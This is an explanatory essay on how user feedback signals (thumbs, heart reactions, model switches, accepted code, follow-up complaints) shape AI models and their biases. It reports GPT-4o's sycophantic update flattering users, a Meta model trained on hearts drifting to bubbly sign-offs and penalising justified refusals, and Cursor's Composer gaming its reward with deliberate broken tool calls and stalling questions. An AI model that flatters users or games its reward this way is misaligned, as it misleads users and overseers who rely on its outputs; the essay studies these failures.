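If 1,000 people each tossed a coin to choose, A's share would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. In the urn, it falls in that range about 6% of the time. The urn share doesn't measure quality, since the options don't differ in quality. It still looks like a settled fact about taste, because after 10,000 draws the next 100 can move it by at most one percentage point.

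Real users can reject what they see. Suppose a drawn option gains a ball in the urn only when the person likes it, and 60% of people like A but only 50% like B. A eventually dominates, but slowly. Once the counts are large, the number of A balls has to grow about 64-fold before the ratio of B balls to A balls halves. So an early lead for B could last for a very long time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a recommendation service's logs would learn the service's biases more thoroughly than a simpler system would, and so skew the next logs even more.

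### Thumbs and the flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

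An invented example shows how a reasonable signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

Training favours candour when w is below one third and flattery when it is above, so a change in w can reverse the model's behaviour even if both signals stay the same.

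Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. Judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT, they seemed to like it. The update also did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

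The users' ratings may have accurately recorded what they liked at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may press thumbs-up on an encouraging answer long before she finds out whether it was good advice. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The mistake affected more people because the model was the default. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time and had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Most people therefore got the new personality without choosing it or knowing about it.

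We can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI thinks other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory and training data, may also have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn more "Love Reactions", the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

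Leaving a heart takes a long press on the message, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. Hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The reward model learned to distinguish messages with a heart from those without, so it treated a missing heart as a negative signal, even though a person who gets a correct tax calculation may close the app without leaving one.

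The reward model predicted very well how often users would give hearts. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Other effects |
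|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | none (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower helpfulness score, lower safety score |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall in helpfulness, similar fall in safety |

The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often gave hearts at the end of a chat. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since few people love an answer that refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

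The study's introduction claims a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness and safety scores both fall in the study's own comparison, although they come from other reward models rather than users.

The 28% increase in hearts is also small in absolute terms. If the baseline was near 0.1%, hearts rose from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. If that share means hearts per message, and if the relationship were causal and held for tiny changes, the extra hearts would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. So although the experiment is strong evidence that training on a reaction produces more of it, it only weakly supports the conclusion that users were better off.

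Replacing hearts with more careful judgments doesn't solve the whole problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. All five tended to score a confident wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a note of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Developers had trained several of the newer models on data curated to remove a bias toward long answers, and these models tended to give long answers lower scores, even correct ones. Fein and colleagues could reduce the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation, but sycophancy was harder to remove.

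### What a switch of model tells the router

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company kept training the router that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow models on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. OpenAI said this improved the router over time.

Switching models is informative because the user has usually seen one model's answer and decided to try another. But only users with a model menu can switch. Free users had none at launch, so most switches must have come from subscribers. OpenAI later added Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and chief executive Sam Altman expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

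Suppose the router sends 1,000 hard questions to the fast model, and in 300 cases the person would have preferred the slow model's answer. If only one in ten of these people knows about the menu and uses it, the log contains 30 switches to the slow model. A router that treats everyone else as satisfied would estimate its error rate at 3% instead of 30%. If those 30 people are mostly programmers, it may also learn that programming questions need the slow model and medical questions don't.

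Data on switches also excludes people who leave. If the unnamed source in the WIRED report was right that long waits reduced daily users, some of them closed the app without touching the menu, so the router would have had no switch to learn from. OpenAI may have noticed the decline only because it was also counting daily users.

Fortune (2025) reports that many people blamed the router for the backlash at GPT-5's launch. The backlash is good evidence of users' anger but not of how well the router chose models, because OpenAI had removed the older models on the same day.

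Questions can be routed for reasons other than preference. The router also sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. The Decoder points out that free users lost this feature when OpenAI removed the router for them, though OpenAI says the fast model that replaced it does better on safety tests. Someone in distress may never think of switching models, so a router trained only on switches would be unlikely to learn to redirect these messages.

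### Accepted and rejected code

The code editor Cursor collects far more reactions than a chatbot does. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They explain the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

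0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model earns the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the edits that might follow it.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75.

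This helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, and it also shows why the acceptance rate is a poor measure on its own. A model can raise the rate by withholding any suggestion that is doubtful. Withheld suggestions score zero whether or not the programmer would have wanted them, so nobody can tell from the log which good ones she missed.

Pressing Tab is also a weak sign of approval, since a programmer can accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a different problem with its rival product, Copilot, where a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimise for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and reports that this number rose by 20%.

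Quick habits such as pressing Tab may also reveal less about what people want than slower decisions do. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that people show more prejudice when they choose automatically, so algorithms that learn from automatic choices will overstate how prejudiced people want to be. Their laboratory experiment supported this. They also audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India, one that ranked friends' posts, which people react to fairly automatically, and one that suggested new friends, whom people choose with more thought. The post-ranking algorithm favoured posts by friends from the user's own group, such as white friends of white users, while the friend-suggestion algorithm showed no detectable bias. The two algorithms do different jobs, so automatic behaviour may not be the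 only reason for the difference.

Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' responses, updates the model and releases it again as often as every five hours. Cursor offers the updated versions through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, so the data exclude programmers who pick their own.

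In a randomised test of a new version of Composer, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays is better evidence than a keypress, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in what its reward counted. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt in which the model made a broken tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that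 the model was editing less and changed the reward.

### Follow-up messages

Few people press a feedback button, but many tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer. For example, "Could you label the y-axis?" suggests that the first graph was incomplete. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled such messages by hand in 109 conversations from two public collections, one from Chatbot Arena and the other, WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Later turns come only from people who continued the conversation, so the results leave out users who were satisfied at once and users who gave up.

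Praise was rare, and some of it was a poor guide to quality. In the Arena data, many prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users were encouraging it to continue. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised could therefore teach it different behaviour depending on whose chats were used.

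*WildReward* (2026), which uses WildChat to train a reward model, raises the problem of users who complain when a model correctly refuses a request. It filters the data to extract valid feedback. Liu and colleagues found refusals in less than 3% of answers, with no clear difference between answers that drew complaints and those that didn't, so refusals probably explain few complaints.

The feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o mini classified the messages in whole conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, it was right only 55% of the time.

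Liu and colleagues also used the content of complaints, having a stronger model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's complaint. They compared the rewrite with an answer the same model wrote from scratch. A reward model given the complaint scored the rewrite higher 48% of the time, compared with only 19% for one that wasn't given it. Using the content of complaints in training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A complaint may show what one person wanted but not what the next person with the same question will want.

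### Popularity learned from text

Popularity can also influence a model without any ratings, because people write more about things that are already well known. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, examined this effect in OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of that text, and asked two of the models which of two names was more popular.

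| Correlation with number of mentions | All names | Most-mentioned half | Least-mentioned half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's judgments | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Larger model's judgments | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The models' judgments closely follow their training text when one name is famous and the other obscure. The first column probably exaggerates the general pattern, because Mozafari and colleagues selected only the most and least mentioned names in their sample.

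They conclude that the judgments follow the training text more than they follow Wikipedia's readers. These correlations can't establish that, because each compares a measure with the number of mentions, and none compares the judgments with page views. The two sources also overlap heavily, because people write about the topics that others read about.

A model that can identify famous products won't necessarily recommend them. But if it does favour familiar names, its recommendations can lead to more sales, more reviews and more text for the next model to learn from, the same feedback loop as in the urn example.

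### Tools that agents choose

When an AI agent chooses a weather or translation service, its user may never see the alternatives. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven language models choose among such tools. They built ten groups of five tools that could do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, so that each tool came first in the list once.

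They measured bias as the distance from equal use,

bias = ½ × Σ |share of tool i − 1/5|.

The unevenness of a model's choices among five tools can be scored from 0, if it uses all five equally, to 0.8, if it always uses the same one. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A model that used one tool 55% of the time and split the rest equally would score 0.35. The same measure, applied to the position of the chosen tool in the list, ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Models relied more on position when no tool stood out.

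Of the identified causes of models' tool choices, wording mattered most. Models tended to choose tools whose descriptions resembled the request. Scrambling the description of the most popular tool in each group redirected about 42% of a Gemini model's choices on average. A seller could therefore gain users by rewriting a description without improving the service.

Exposure in training also mattered. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model extra pretraining on text about one language-identification tool, the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An equal share would have been 20%, so repetition alone didn't make the tool dominant.

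Equal use is the right standard only if the tools are equally good. One weather service may be faster, cheaper or more reliable than the others, and an agent would be right to favour it. The tests covered models from 2025 and earlier, and larger models showed less bias than smaller ones, so current agents may be less biased.

The proposed remedy is to have a model list the tools that can handle a request and then choose among them at random. The model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice also helps anyone who studies the logs, because each listed tool has a known probability of being chosen. The company could then compare how well the tools perform and stop choosing at random once one proves better.

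### Why developers use these signals

The usual alternative is to pay people to judge answers, which has its own selection effects. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. An annotator can judge whether a travel plan reads well, but she won't take the trip and find out whether the plan works.

Users also bring a huge number of real tasks. In their account of Composer's training, Jackson and colleagues argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. They add that cheating is harder to hide from people who need working code than from an automated test, so each trick the model learns reveals a fault in the reward. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but such a reward is hard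 to design. Composer's tricks came to light because they disrupted work that programmers could check, whereas many of GPT-4o's users enjoyed the flattery.

Most of the safeguards that developers describe add other evidence to user behaviour. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. Meta trains for helpfulness and safety as well as heart reactions, and warns that training on hearts alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

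OpenAI also planned an early test phase for volunteers, who may notice problems that a thumbs-down can't express. But people who volunteer to test ChatGPT probably like it more than most. To learn why people leave, a company would have to contact a random sample of former users, and many of them wouldn't reply.
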